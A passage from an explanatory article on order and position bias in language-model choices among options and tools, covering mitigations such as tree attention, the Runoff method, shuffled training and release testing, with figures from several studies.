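The fixed correction estimates how strongly the model favours each position and subtracts that from every answer. It didn't help, which suggests that most of the sensitivity to order varied from question to question. Position effects in tool choice similarly vary with the listings.

Tree attention gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. The model processes each option using only the question and that option's own earlier words, and every option starts at the same position number. Only a final token, which the model uses to score the options, draws on all of them. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) describes a similar design. Tree attention needs one pass however many options there are. The median time rose from 35.5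 to 38.7 milliseconds for short questions, but from 413 to 598 milliseconds for long texts.

This might not work as well in an agent that writes text. Wang and colleagues tested an older version of the idea, which also hides the documents from one another and gives them the same positions. On judgements about reasoning problems, Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% with it, compared with 65.3% normally and 73.4% with PINE. One possible reason is that judging two long answers requires closer comparison than picking a category. Another is that Liu and colleagues trained their model to choose among options, while Wang and colleagues changed a general language model without retraining it.

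### A workaround for closed models

Runoff, a method from *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), achieves much the same from outside the model. It first asks the model about each option alone, so the list's order can't affect the scores. It keeps the top three options, or more if the model is unsure. The model then compares these finalists in several orders, so that each appears once in every position, and Runoff averages the results. The scores set the first of these orders, so the order of the original list never affects the choice.

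Without Runoff, shuffling the options changed 13.2% of answers from GPT-6 Luna, a closed model. With Runoff, it changed none, and accuracy rose slightly, from 75.4% to 77.0%. Runoff also reduced the share of changed answers from Jev, from 5.3% to 0.9%. That share didn't reach zero because Jev sometimes gives different answers to identical requests.

With 20 options and three finalists, Runoff has the model read each option alone, then read the three finalists in three different orders, for a total of 29 option readings. Rotating the full list would take 400. However, Runoff's first step can discard the right answer. On a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with full rotation.

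The first step could also improve the filter that Blankenstein and colleagues use. If the filter checked each tool on its own instead of reading the whole list, order couldn't influence which tools it kept. The program could then draw at random from the ones that passed. Nobody has tested this combination on equivalent tools.

### Training and longer reasoning

Training on shuffled options can make a model less sensitive to order, but the shuffling itself contributes fairly little. *Maya a1* reports that Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters, changed its answer to 25.8% of questions when the options were reordered. Further training cut this to 11.4% without shuffling and to 7.2% with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the tasks better. Average accuracy rose from 69% to about 86% with or without shuffling, and a model that knows the right answer depends less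 on the order of the options.

Training Laya with a layout that keeps the options separate, much like tree attention, cut the changes caused by reordering to 0.5%. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because the test questions came from the same source as the training data.

Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit from shuffling when they trained for longer. After four passes through the data, the loss from order was 9.5 points with reshuffling and 14.2 with a fixed order. But a model trained for a single pass with no remedy lost only 10.4 points. The extra passes seem to have made the model more sensitive to order, which cancelled most of the benefit.

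Both studies used questions with right answers. To train an agent on equivalent tools, a developer would first have to decide which behaviour to reward. Rewarding the same pick in both orders could teach the agent to prefer one provider, while rewarding an even split would teach it to choose at random, which a simple program can do with less computation.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues found that when reasoning models answered questions from several documents, their performance depended less on where the relevant document was. They recommend longer reasoning as a general remedy.

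*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias grew stronger when four small models explained their reasoning before making economic choices. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

The type of task may explain the difference. More reasoning can help a model find the answer to a question about documents. A choice that depends on preference may have no correct answer, so the model could lean towards one option early and spend the rest of its reasoning justifying it. The models also differed in size and training, so this explanation remains untested.

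*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on a range of human-like biases. The reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four model families. The test covered much more than list order, but it gives no reason to assume that reasoning removes biases in general. We still need an experiment that gives one model the same pairs of equivalent tools in both orders, with short and long reasoning.

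### Testing every release

An update can change an agent's position preferences, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so developers can't assume that earlier test results still hold. Larger models aren't a dependable solution either. Liu and colleagues found that, on two of their tests, a decision model with 27 billion parameters lost only about three points less from reordering than one with 2.2 billion.

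A basic test would give each new release pairs of identical tools, with both the order and the names swapped. It should cover several subjects, because GPT-5.4-mini's gap was about twice as large on some tasks as on others. It should also include tools that differ in realistic ways and use the agent's normal instructions and reasoning settings. The margin of error for a first-slot gap is up to 10 points either way with 400 independent choices and up to 5 with 1,600. Repeating one request at temperature zero adds almost no information, so the test needs many different requests.

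Long lists need separate tests. Lin and colleagues found that small models' picks moved further towards the front as the number of candidates grew. On one task, Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were 20.

Liu and colleagues counted a question as right only if the answer was right in every order tested, and they tested as many orders as there were options. They report that, by this measure, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. The extra orders alone could produce a similar drop. A model with an independent 0.5% chance of error in each order would get 98% of questions right in all of 4 orders but only 47% right in all of 151. The share of answers that change between two random orders is a fairer way to compare lists of different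 lengths.

Even a thorough test is out of date once the model changes, which can happen without notice. Developers can fix the model version where the provider allows it, or repeat the test on a schedule. Huang and colleagues note that Jev's documentation already advises users to reorder their options and check that the answer stays the same.

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing each shopping agent's position biases and its sensitivity to prices, ratings and badges, so that people could compare models and releases. Sellers could also use the dashboards to decide which positions are worth buying. A large marketplace can already learn the same things by experimenting on its own pages, so the dashboards would mainly inform small sellers, developers and the people who use the agents.
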